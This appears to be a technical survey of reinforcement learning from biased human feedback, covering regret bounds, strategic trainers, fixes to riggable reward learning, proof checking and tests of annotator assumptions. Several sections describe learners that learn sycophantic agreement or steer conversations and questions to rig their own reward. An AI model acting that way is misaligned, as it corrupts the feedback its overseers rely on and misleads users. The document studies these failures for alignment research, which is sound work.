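The algorithm needs to allow for the bias. The paper gives an example in which a learner that treats its trainers as unbiased has regret of order $\min(\omega\sqrt{K}, K)$. With the numbers above, this is 10,000, the largest regret possible. The crucial step in the argument relies on earlier work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with noisy scores.

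A version of the correct-or-agree example shows how a small bias can do so much damage. Suppose one trainer compares the chatbot's replies with a reference reply that is as good as agreeing. An accurate trainer would prefer the correction to the reference 73% of the time and the agreeing reply 50% of the time. The chatbot tests each kind of reply 100 times, then uses the one the trainer preferred more often for the rest of its 10,000 episodes. If the trainer prefers the correction only 33% of the time during the tests and is accurate otherwise, the total deviation is $100 \times 0.4 = 40$. The chatbot will almost certainly settle on agreeing. Including the tests, it then agrees in 9,900 episodes and loses 0.23 in each, for a total regret of about 2,300.

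If the budget of 40 is known in advance, the chatbot can test each reply 500 times instead. The trainer can then narrow the difference between the two averages by at most 40/500 = 0.08, too little to hide a gap of 0.23. Testing the worse reply 500 times loses about 115 in total reward.

The paper's algorithm gives less weight to a comparison if the learner knew little about the runs in it, because a wrong answer does the most damage there. It also widens its margins of error to allow for $\omega$, so it needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. If the developer sets this limit too low, the only guarantee left is that regret won't exceed $K$. A sensible default is $\sqrt{K/M}$, because it at most doubles a bound that already contains a term of that size.

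### Bias that never stops

A budget of 100 over 10,000 episodes allows a deviation of one percentage point per comparison. If trainers keep deviating at that rate, $\omega$ grows with the number of episodes:

| Episodes | $\omega$ | Bound with 4 trainers | Bound with 100 trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,100 |

With 4 trainers, the bound per episode falls from 0.015 to 0.0105, but it cannot fall below 0.01. The lower bound also grows in proportion to $K$, so no other algorithm can guarantee that regret levels off.

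Adding trainers reduces noise but, like taking a majority vote, doesn't remove a bias they share. That bias can be as large as the budget $\omega$ allows, however many trainers there are. Opposite biases would partly cancel, but a worst-case bound must hold even without this cancellation.

A large $\omega$ doesn't prove harm, because the budget also includes harmless deviations. Trainers who choose the correction over agreement 55% of the time, where accurate ones would choose it 73% of the time, use up 1,800 of the budget over 10,000 comparisons. A learner that picks whichever response trainers choose more often would still learn to correct the user. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) gives a condition under which constant bias causes lasting harm. If evaluators are biased against one group of actions and the learner doesn't adjust for this, regret grows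 in proportion to the number of rounds when the best action is in that group but an action from the other group looks best. Trainers who choose agreement 62% of the time meet this condition.

### Trainers who improve with practice

People may become better judges with practice. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, cite behavioural studies in which people refined their preferences by using a system. In their model, a trainer at round $t$ misjudges the difference in value between two options by at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. This limit stays constant if $\rho = 1$ and shrinks faster the smaller $\rho$ is. Over $T$ rounds, the bias adds up to at most order $T^\rho$.

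They prove that no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of $\max(\sqrt{T}, T^\rho)$, even if it knows $\rho$, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. At $\rho = 0.5$, the bias adds no more regret than the noise does. At $\rho = 0.75$, the bias has faded to a tenth of its original size by round 10,000, but $T^\rho$ is then 1,000, ten times $\sqrt{T}$. The learner still keeps improving, unlike one whose trainers have a constant bias. Ignoring constant factors, its average regret per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

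A bias that fades may be no easier to deal with than one that can appear at any time. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2025) proved a lower bound of the same order as the one for fading bias, but for an adversary who can flip the outcomes of comparisons outright. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint that fading doesn't help, because the two results cover different kinds of problem. In Cheng and colleagues' problem, the learner searches a continuous range of options for a single peak. As it closes in, the remaining candidates differ less and less, so even a small bias can hide which is best.

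Whether a bias fades also depends on its source. Someone discovering their own taste in music learns more about it from every song, but a trainer who believes that muscle turns into fat doesn't find out that this is false by choosing between two replies.

### Correcting for known and unknown error rates

A learner that knows its trainers' error rates can correct for them even if the bias never fades, as Wang, Liu and Li's method did with marks. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, assume that each evaluator reports the true preference with probability $\eta$ and the opposite otherwise. If an evaluator with $\eta = 0.8$ prefers the correction 64% of the time, the learner can work back to the true rate:

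$$\frac{0.64 - (1-\eta)}{2\eta - 1} = \frac{0.64 - 0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

With this correction, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the average of $(2\eta-1)^2$ over the evaluators. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64 to that average, and so does one who is right 10% of the time, because the learner can reverse the answers. One who is right 60% of the time contributes only 0.04. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order $\omega$, which applies when the learner knows only the total deviation, not its form.

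When the error rates are unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating the preferences and estimating each evaluator's $\eta$. Tang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order plus an error term that reflects how far off the learner's estimated margins of error may be. Unless that term shrinks as training goes on, the bound doesn't show that average regret falls to zero. In their experiments, their algorithms had up to 86.9% less regret than other methods.

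As in Everitt and colleagues' mirrored world, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether evaluators are mostly right or mostly wrong. The algorithm keeps its estimates close to an initial guess about each evaluator, so that guess determines which of the two it concludes. The model also assumes that an evaluator is equally unreliable on every comparison, which isn't true of trainers who favour agreement.

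### Trainers who answer strategically

Some trainers may know which reply they prefer but report a different one to change the final policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ trainers who each have their own reward function. The aim is to maximise the average of these rewards, which takes the place of the true reward.

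Suppose five trainers are choosing between two replies. Four of them each give accuracy a weight of 0.25, and the fifth cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. None of them cares about formality.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Formality | Total from honest reports | Total if the fifth trainer lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

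If everyone is honest, a method that adds up the reported rewards chooses reply A, which is worth nothing to the fifth trainer. If that trainer claims to care only about formality, with a weight of 1, the method chooses reply B. The fifth trainer gains 0.1, and the true total falls from 0.9 to 0.1. When trainers compare replies, one can exaggerate in the same way by consistently choosing the more formal reply where an honest trainer would sometimes choose the other. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same construction to show that one trainer can destroy almost all of the achievable reward. The construction works because the other four trainers have weak preferences, so one exaggerated report can outweigh all of theirs.

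A method is strategyproof if no trainer can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others do. The researchers prove that any strategyproof method does badly in some cases, even with unlimited data. Their proof turns the learning method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, the same voter always gets their favourite.

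Suppose the chosen voter's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. Another option is everyone else's favourite and the chosen voter's close second, so it is worth nearly 1 to each of the $k$ trainers. The method picks the first option, with a total reward of 1, over the second, with a total of nearly $k$. It therefore achieves only about $1/k$ of the best possible reward, or a fifth with five trainers. A rule that only chooses between two fixed options is no better, because both may be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing at random among such rules doesn't help either.

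With only two possible replies, as in the correct-or-agree example, a simple majority vote is strategyproof and gives no trainer special power. But it ignores how strongly trainers prefer one reply to the other, so it won't always maximise the average reward.

For larger problems, the researchers propose the pessimistic median. This method estimates how much weight each trainer puts on each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. In the example, four trainers give formality a weight of 0 and one claims 1, so the median stays at 0 despite the lie. In general, exaggerating doesn't help, because a trainer already above the median can't raise it by going higher.

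The guarantee requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. The two replies above violate the second condition because warmth is available only with formality. Each trainer's comparisons must also cover the whole range of possible policies. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per trainer, a trainer can then gain at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying. The method is only approximately strategyproof because errors in the estimated weights can shift a median.

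The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

apart from a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding trainers shrinks $\sqrt{d/k}$ but enlarges $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so the number of comparisons per trainer has to grow faster than $k^2$ for the whole bound to shrink.

The $\sqrt{d/k}$ part also depends on a lemma that the median of many trainers' weights is close to their mean. This is true if preferences are symmetric, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of trainers slightly prefer agreement, by 0.1, and 40% strongly prefer correction, by 1. On average they prefer correction by 0.34, but the median trainer prefers agreement, and recruiting more trainers with the same mix of views won't change that.

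Trainers can also be wrong when they answer honestly. If most of them share a user's false belief, the pessimistic median will teach the chatbot to agree with it.

### Learners that steer their trainers

A fixed budget is harder to justify when the learner can affect what its trainers see. Suppose trainers are accurate except on 1% of subjects, where they choose the correction 38% of the time instead of 73%. Over 10,000 conversations on random subjects, their total deviation is about 35. A chatbot that learns to steer conversations towards those subjects could raise it to 3,500. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* allows for this by requiring the budget to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might follow, so the budget for these trainers would have to be 3,500 from the start. People's feedback can also change with the learner's behaviour,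 as it did when people training a virtual dog praised or criticised the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study learners that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Asking a question is an action like any other for such a learner, so it may choose whom to ask based on the answer it expects.

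They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward it arrives at depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. Their weaker condition concerns averages. For each possible history $h$ of actions and observations, let $\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$ be the average of the reward functions that the process might then settle on. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

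is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the run onwards. Otherwise it is riggable, and the learner can push the outcome towards a reward that is easier to earn.

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. The same process can be of any kind, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

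| What the child believes | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, regardless of the other | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, the child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, but which parent it asks still determines its goal whenever they disagree. If the child knows what each will say, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

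A riggable learner may even do something worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been a point better under both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process would lead to one if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

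They also tested learners on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, the learner knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them, so its goal remained an even mixture of the two rewards, and it went straight for the banker's money. This earned it 4.9 under the mixed reward but −0.1 under the doctor's reward. Going for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned it 0.9 under the doctor's reward.

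Their remedy is to define the correct reward as the one the learner would have been given if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The learner then gains nothing by influencing her answer, because its actual behaviour no longer affects which reward is correct. The remedy requires the learner to work out what she would have said, and someone to define terms such as "asking" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the process while the learner is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. The remedy also leaves the mother's own biases in place, since it takes her answer as correct.

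### Limiting the error in every comparison

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) replace the total budget with a limit on each comparison. They assume that the trainers' choice probability differs from the ideal one by at most $\rho$ for every pair of replies the chatbot could produce. The same limit applies wherever the chatbot steers the conversation. This $\rho$ is unrelated to the rate at which bias fades in Cheng and colleagues' work.

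The chatbot then trains against the worst set of choice probabilities within the limit. This sounds difficult to compute, but it only adds a simple penalty. Let $s$ be the difference in learned reward that the policy implies between two replies, and let $p$ be the probability that trainers choose the first. The usual training loss for this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s),$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the first reply. Because $\log\sigma(s) - \log\sigma(-s) = s$, changing $p$ by $\rho$ raises the loss by at most $\rho|s|$. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times the average size of the reward gaps, so the chatbot pays for every strong preference it learns.

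In the correct-or-agree example, if we hold the pairs of replies fixed, the penalty moves the fitted choice probability towards 50% by $\rho$ and stops there. At $\beta = 2$ the chatbot then agrees with the false belief this often:

| Limit $\rho$ | After biased trainers | After accurate trainers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 30% |

The penalty protects against biased trainers by making the chatbot learn less from all trainers. The biased trainers differ from the accurate ones by 35 percentage points, and with a limit that large, the chatbot learns nothing from either group and stays at the base policy's 30%.

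Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the worst-case objective. This guarantee is weaker than a regret bound, and it holds only for a simple class of policies that choose from a finite set of replies. Developers must also choose $\rho$ without knowing how biased their trainers are.

A small simulation trained policies on comparisons that favoured a misleading style and measured the loss, where lower is better. With a limit of 0.075, robust training reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and raised the loss under ideal comparisons from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A policy that had learned nothing would have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.6931$ in both cases. The average reward gap also shrank almost to zero, so the robust policy was protected from the bias mainly because training had barely changed it.

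## Checking a proof by hand and by machine

Published proofs in reinforcement learning are sometimes wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper that needed an erratum because one of its major results was entirely wrong, and a well-known textbook whose second edition had to repair a major gap in the first. Zhang adds that experts know of other gaps that nobody has publicly documented.

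Trying the smallest possible case is often enough to find such an error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" learned rewards, for which no change of policy raises the learned reward while lowering the true one. For a finite set of policies, the theorem guarantees an unhackable learned reward that distinguishes between at least some of the policies but doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. The corrected version requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line.

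An example with two policies shows why the theorem needs this condition. Suppose a chatbot can either always correct the user or always agree, and correcting is better. A learned reward that distinguishes between these policies either ranks correcting first, as the true reward does, or ranks agreeing first and is hackable. So the reward described in the theorem doesn't exist in this case, which the condition excludes because two points always lie on a line.

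### Four checks by hand

Claims about biased trainers usually involve a few possible worlds, some data and a bound on regret. Four checks will find many of the mistakes:

1. Write down how likely each label is in each world, and see whether the worlds differ.
2. Let the number of samples go to infinity. If a lower bound falls to zero, the theorem leaves open whether enough data would remove the harm.
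3. Put in ordinary numbers, and compare the bound with the largest loss that is possible at all.
4. Compare the theorem with the summary in the abstract, symbol by symbol.

A working paper makes a good test. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, studies trainers whose feedback is systematically wrong on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, with bias of strength $\varepsilon$. There are two possible worlds, and they differ only on those prompts. The paper's lower bound on the regret after $n$ comparisons, in the worse of the two worlds, is

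$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the KL divergence between the labels the two worlds produce for one biased prompt. The bound holds only if $\gamma$ is the reward, averaged over all prompts, that a policy loses by choosing the worse reply on every biased prompt.

Suppose the possible replies are again to correct the user or to agree, and that trainers pick the better reply only 40% of the time on biased prompts, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They then choose the correction 40% of the time in the world where correcting is better, and 60% of the time in the world where agreeing is better. The labels differ, and their divergence is

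$$\kappa = 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.081.$$

On average $n\alpha$ of the comparisons concern biased prompts, so the total divergence is $n\alpha\kappa$. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then gives Gaikwad's bound.

The bound falls to zero as $n$ grows. If 5% of prompts are biased, it is $0.0043\gamma$ after 1,000 comparisons. The bound is correct but loose, because a real learner would lose more than that. With about 50 comparisons on biased prompts, a learner that knows the labels there are reversed can pick whichever reply trainers chose less often. It will be wrong about 8% of the time, for an average loss of $0.08\gamma$.

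In one version of the abstract, however, Gaikwad writes that "any learning algorithm needs exponentially many samples" to tell the worlds apart, and gives the number as $\exp(n\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. But $n$ is itself the number of samples, so this expression can't be the number required. The exponential in the theorem describes how fast the bound shrinks, which favors the learner. The bound falls to a thousandth of $\gamma$ after about 1,360 comparisons and to a millionth after about 3,070. The error rate of the simple learner above also falls exponentially, so the number of comparisons it needs for a given error rate grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, not exponentially.

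Another version of the paper has a different theorem, and ordinary numbers reveal three mistakes in it. In that version, the better reply is worth $2\gamma$ more than the worse one on each biased prompt. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Claim | Value claimed | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| The divergence per biased comparison is at most $8\varepsilon^2$ | at most 0.080 | 0.081 |
| After one biased comparison, the chance of a wrong guess is at least $\frac12 e^{-\kappa}$ | at least 46% | 40% |
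| With few enough comparisons, regret is at least $\gamma/5$ in one of the worlds | at least $0.2\gamma$ | at most $0.1\gamma$ |

Replacing 8 with 9 repairs the first claim for every $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, the range the paper allows. Replacing $\frac12$ with $\frac14$ repairs the claim about guessing. The claim about regret is more seriously wrong. Even a policy that chose the worse reply on every biased prompt would lose only $2\alpha\gamma$, which is $0.1\gamma$ when $\alpha = 0.05$. The theorem covers every $\alpha$ up to a quarter, but its proof works only when $\alpha$ is at least a fifth.

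### When the labels are identical

So far, trainers have favoured the worse reply in both worlds. The feedback rule behind the $\gamma/4$ bound can also be read more literally, so that the direction of the bias flips between the worlds along with the better reply. With only two replies, the flips cancel:

| | Correcting is better | Agreeing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers choose the better reply | 60% | 40% |
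| Trainers choose the correction | 60% | 60% |

The labels are now the same in both worlds, as they were for the trainers who chose agreement 73% of the time. If a wrong choice causes the same loss in either world, the learner loses at least $\gamma/2$ in one of them, however many comparisons it sees. After 1,000 comparisons, that is more than 100 times the theorem's bound of $0.0043\gamma$. The theorem is still true, because $\gamma/2$ is above its bound, but it doesn't show that the harm is permanent. In this case, "exponentially many samples" understates how many the learner needs, because no number would be enough.

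As a remedy, Gaikwad proposes a calibration oracle, a source of information that flags the prompts on which feedback is biased. According to the abstract, a learner with this oracle needs only on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ queries instead of exponentially many.

If trainers favour the worse reply in both worlds, a learner faces no exponential barrier even without flags, though flags still reduce the number of labels it needs. In Gaikwad's construction, the two replies are equally good on all other prompts, and trainers choose between them at random. A learner without flags can therefore pool all its comparisons and look for a small difference in how often trainers choose the correction, which is 49.5% of the time in one world and 50.5% in the other. It needs about 20,000 comparisons to reduce its error rate to 8%. A learner with flags can have trainers label only the biased prompts,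 so it needs about 50 labels instead of 20,000. Both learners still have to know that the labels are reversed.

If the labels are identical, the flag is useless on its own because it shows that trainers are biased on a certain prompt, but not whether they favor the better reply or the worse one.

In the version with the $\gamma/5$ theorem, Gaikwad's proof that the oracle works avoids this difficulty by assuming different trainers, whose bias is smaller than the true difference between the replies, so the better reply still wins most comparisons. The algorithm asks repeatedly about a flagged prompt and adopts the majority's choice. With the trainers from the lower bound, who pick the better reply only 40% of the time, it would adopt the worse reply, and asking more often would make this more certain. The two theorems therefore describe different problems, and subtracting one bound from the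 other doesn't show how much the oracle helps.

Flags could still help a developer who can send the difficult prompts elsewhere. Gaikwad considers letting the learner abstain and pass such a prompt to a person, at a cost. This works if that person knows the answer, and the flags then show where an expert's time is best spent.

### Letting a model checker do the calculation

Software can do all of the arithmetic for a small environment. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm take a finite description of states, actions and probabilities, and calculate the highest or lowest expected reward that any policy can achieve. They suit counterexamples well because a counterexample is a finite environment plus a claim about its best policy.

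A model of the corridor in which a trainer's praise makes walking back and forth more rewarding than reaching the goal needs four states: square A, square B, the goal and an extra state called "stopped". The stopped state replaces discounting. On each move, the learner has a 10% chance of entering it, after which it receives no more reward. The learner therefore receives a reward that is $t$ moves away with probability $0.9^t$, so the expected total without discounting equals the discounted return at $\gamma = 0.9$.

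The model also needs two separate sets of rewards, one for what the trainer gives and one for what the outcome is really worth. The check then takes three queries:

1. Ask for the highest expected total of the trainer's rewards, and for a policy that achieves it. The answer is about 2.9, from a policy that turns back at B.
2. Fix that policy and ask for its expected true reward, which is 0.
3. Ask for the highest expected true reward of any policy, which is 0.9.

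The regret is therefore 0.9. The software checks every policy, so nobody had to guess which ones to compare. This matters in larger environments, where a person inventing a counterexample can easily overlook a policy that earns even more feedback and also does the task.

When policies tie under the trainer's rewards, the software may return any of them. For example, if the trainer's punishment for a step back is exactly 0.71, going to the goal and cycling both earn 1.9. A claim that the trainer's feedback *must* lead to failure would then be false, but one run of the software could seem to confirm it. The safe way is to delete every action that isn't optimal under the trainer's rewards, then compute both the lowest and the highest true reward among the remaining policies. Here those are 0 and 0.9.

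Rounding can create or hide such ties. The usual method repeatedly improves its estimates and stops when they barely change, which doesn't guarantee that they are close to the right answer. Exact fractions avoid the problem in small models. Some methods also accept only rewards of zero or more, so they can't handle the −0.5 for a step back. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every step fixes this only if the learner also collects 0.5 per step while it waits at the goal, so that every policy's total rises by the same 5 points.

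Each run checks one set of numbers, but both tools can also leave some of the numbers as unknowns and compute a formula. For the corridor, the formula would give the range of punishments and discount factors that make cycling worthwhile. The environment must be small, because a model with just 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, and a chatbot has far more possible replies than that.

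The software also finds the policy that maximises the trainer's reward, which may not be the policy that a particular learner reaches. COACH, which treats feedback as a comment on its last step, learned to finish the corridor from the same feedback. Checking a claim about COACH would require encoding its update rule and including its changing policy in the state.

### What proof assistants have verified

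A theorem about every environment, or every amount of data, needs a proof assistant, which is a program such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from what came before.

The earliest machine-checked proofs about reinforcement learning dealt more with calculating a policy than with learning one. In 2021, Vajjha and colleagues published CertRL, which uses Coq to verify value iteration and policy iteration, two standard ways to compute the best policy when the environment is fully known. Chevallier and Fleuriot, and separately Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, used Isabelle to prove similar results about Markov decision processes (the formal name for environments with states, actions and rewards). Zhang describes all of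 this work as dynamic programming because the algorithms involve no randomness.

Zhang used Lean to verify two algorithms that learn from random experience: Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth in each state, and linear temporal difference learning, which uses a list of features to estimate how good a given policy is. Zhang proved that, with probability 1, Q-learning's estimates converge to the right values and the linear method's estimates converge to a known fixed point. The proofs cover finite environments in which the learner gathers experience with one fixed policy. That policy must be able to reach every state eventually, and its visits to states must not follow a periodic pattern. The size of the updates must shrink as $1/(t+2)^\nu$, with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1, a range that Zhang attributes to the method of proof.

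The project took someone new to Lean three months of part-time work, with help from language models. The equation for the expected update several steps ahead, which most papers would state without comment, took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the total. Writing proofs in this much detail can reveal omissions. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) had AI agents follow strategies designed by people to write detailed Lean proofs for the theory of learning from limited data. They found unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks.

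Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked theorem about a learner trained on biased human feedback. Some of the proofs are only a few lines long, so mathematical difficulty can't be the whole reason. Much of the groundwork already exists. The Lean library *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, whose code has since moved to the larger library Statlib, defines the KL divergence and the risk of a guess based on data. Someone could use these definitions to verify an argument about two worlds.

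The closest result concerns debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a person judges them. The judge's verdicts could serve as a reward for training. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* verifies in Lean that one such protocol reaches the right verdict with high enough probability. The theorem requires that small changes in the judge's answers have only a limited effect on the result. The formalization covers slightly less than the original 2023 paper because it counts only the questions put to the judge and omits limits on memory.

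*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the theory treats human judgement as an oracle that a computation can consult in a single step. A verdict is "right" if it matches what the full computation would produce from the oracle's answers. If the judge believes that muscle can turn into fat, that belief is part of the oracle, so a debate can reach a false conclusion without contradicting the theorem.

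### What the machine takes on trust

A proof assistant would have caught the three mistakes in the table above, because a false inequality has no valid proof. It would not have exposed the problem with the feedback rule. If that rule is read literally, the bound of $(\gamma/4)e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$ is true, so Lean would accept it without revealing that the real loss is at least $\gamma/2$. Lean also cannot check an abstract written in English.

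Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because names alone can mislead. In Lean's mathematical library, `IsMarkovKernel` means only that certain probabilities add up to one. Zhang points out that it has nothing to do with the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

The reader should also check what the proof assumes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that Lean checked all five of its theoretical results with no step left out, but it enters several standard theorems as axioms because Lean's library lacked them in a convenient form. This is reasonable, and the paper lists them all. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on AI coding systems that improve themselves, uses no extra axioms but writes the statistical content of some results into the theorems as hypotheses, so Lean confirms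 only that the conclusions follow if those hypotheses hold. The paper also includes examples in which the assumptions are true, which shows that they don't contradict each other. Any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

A theorem about biased trainers would assume the bias as a hypothesis. Suppose a correction is worth one point more than agreement, but trainers give agreement a bonus of 1.5 points. Lean could verify that training at $\beta = 2$ then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2 \times (1.5 - 1)} \approx 2.72$ and raises agreement from 30% to 54%. It would not verify the 1.5-point bonus, which the user would supply as an assumption.

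*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, according to which anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency rules acts as if they were maximising the average of some utility function. The paper presents this as a rigorous foundation for aligning AI with human preferences. But trainers can satisfy all these rules and still prefer replies that endorse a user's mistake. The theorem then guarantees a utility function that correctly represents their preferences, and that function gives endorsing the mistake a higher score than correcting it.

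## Testing the assumptions on real trainers

A proof can assume that trainers give a 1.5-point bonus for agreement, but only data from people can show whether real trainers do. Each common assumption about trainers predicts a pattern in their answers, so a suitable experiment can refute it.

| Assumption | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers' errors are independent | Three people all get an item wrong only as often as their error rates, multiplied together, imply | Several people answer items with known answers |
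| Errors cancel across people | Majority votes become more accurate as more people vote | The same items, with groups of different sizes |
| Preferences are stable | The share choosing each reply doesn't depend on the day, the wording or the order | Repeated items, some with the order swapped |
| Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model | Log-odds add up along a chain of replies | Many comparisons of every pair among three replies |
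| Only a limited share of cases is biased | Trainers favour the worse reply on no more than that share of prompts | A random sample of prompts with known answers, each judged by many trainers |

In all these tests, researchers should assign items to trainers at random. If people who believe a medical myth choose to label the medical questions, nobody can tell whether wrong answers come from the trainers or from the questions.

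### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose accurate trainers would choose each of two replies half the time, but real trainers choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A common standard for a test is a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no bias and an 80% chance of detecting the bias if there is. The observed share must then lie at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as a detection. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true share has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The number of independent comparisons needed is

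$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

Detecting a preference of 62% takes only about 130 comparisons, but detecting one of 51% takes nearly 20,000.

Labels from the same person are not independent, because someone who favours agreement on one prompt will probably favour it on the next. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person gives $m$ labels, dividing the number of labels by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, gives the effective number. With $\rho = 0.1$, 780 labels are worth:

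| People | Labels each | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1 | 1 | 780 |
| 78 | 10 | 1.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 78 | 8.7 | 90 |

Asking the same ten people for more labels hardly helps, because the effective number of labels can never exceed $10/\rho = 100$. This correction matters for claims about trainers in general, but a developer who only wants to know how these ten people choose can ignore the differences between them.

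An influence shared by everyone, such as a badly worded instruction, raises the number of comparisons needed even more. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for when every pair of judgements is equally correlated. At a correlation of 0.001, the number needed rises from 780 to about 3,500, and above roughly 0.0013 no number is enough.

### Errors that people share

*Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) provides data to test whether annotators' errors are independent. Three crowdworkers classified each of 977 items, and 84.7% of their answers matched a gold standard. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.4% of items and a majority on about 6%. The actual figures were 4.2% and 12%.

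*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by difficult items, by a person's lasting habits and by momentary lapses. Difficult items could explain the excess here, since they mislead many people at once.

Adding people sometimes makes the result worse. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more positive cases when positives were rare. In one experiment, where 10% of cases were positive, the average person missed more than half of them, and larger groups missed more. The same arithmetic applies to the trainers who choose agreement with a false belief 62% of the time. If five of them vote independently, the majority will choose agreement 72% of the time.

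Neither study measured preferences between chatbot replies, so the error rates may not apply there. But a developer could run the same checks on any prompts with known answers.

### Repeated questions and stable preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot replies to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

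Trainers with stable preferences can still choose differently when shown the same pair of replies again, according to the Bradley–Terry model. A trainer who always has an 80% chance of choosing a certain reply will make the same choice twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. A change in how often trainers choose agreement overall, for example from 55% in one session to 65% in the next, would be evidence against stability.

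Swapping the order of the replies tests for another kind of instability. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were. They saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed, and a few pairs contained identical responses. In a preference test, identical replies would be useful because any departure from an even split must come from their position.

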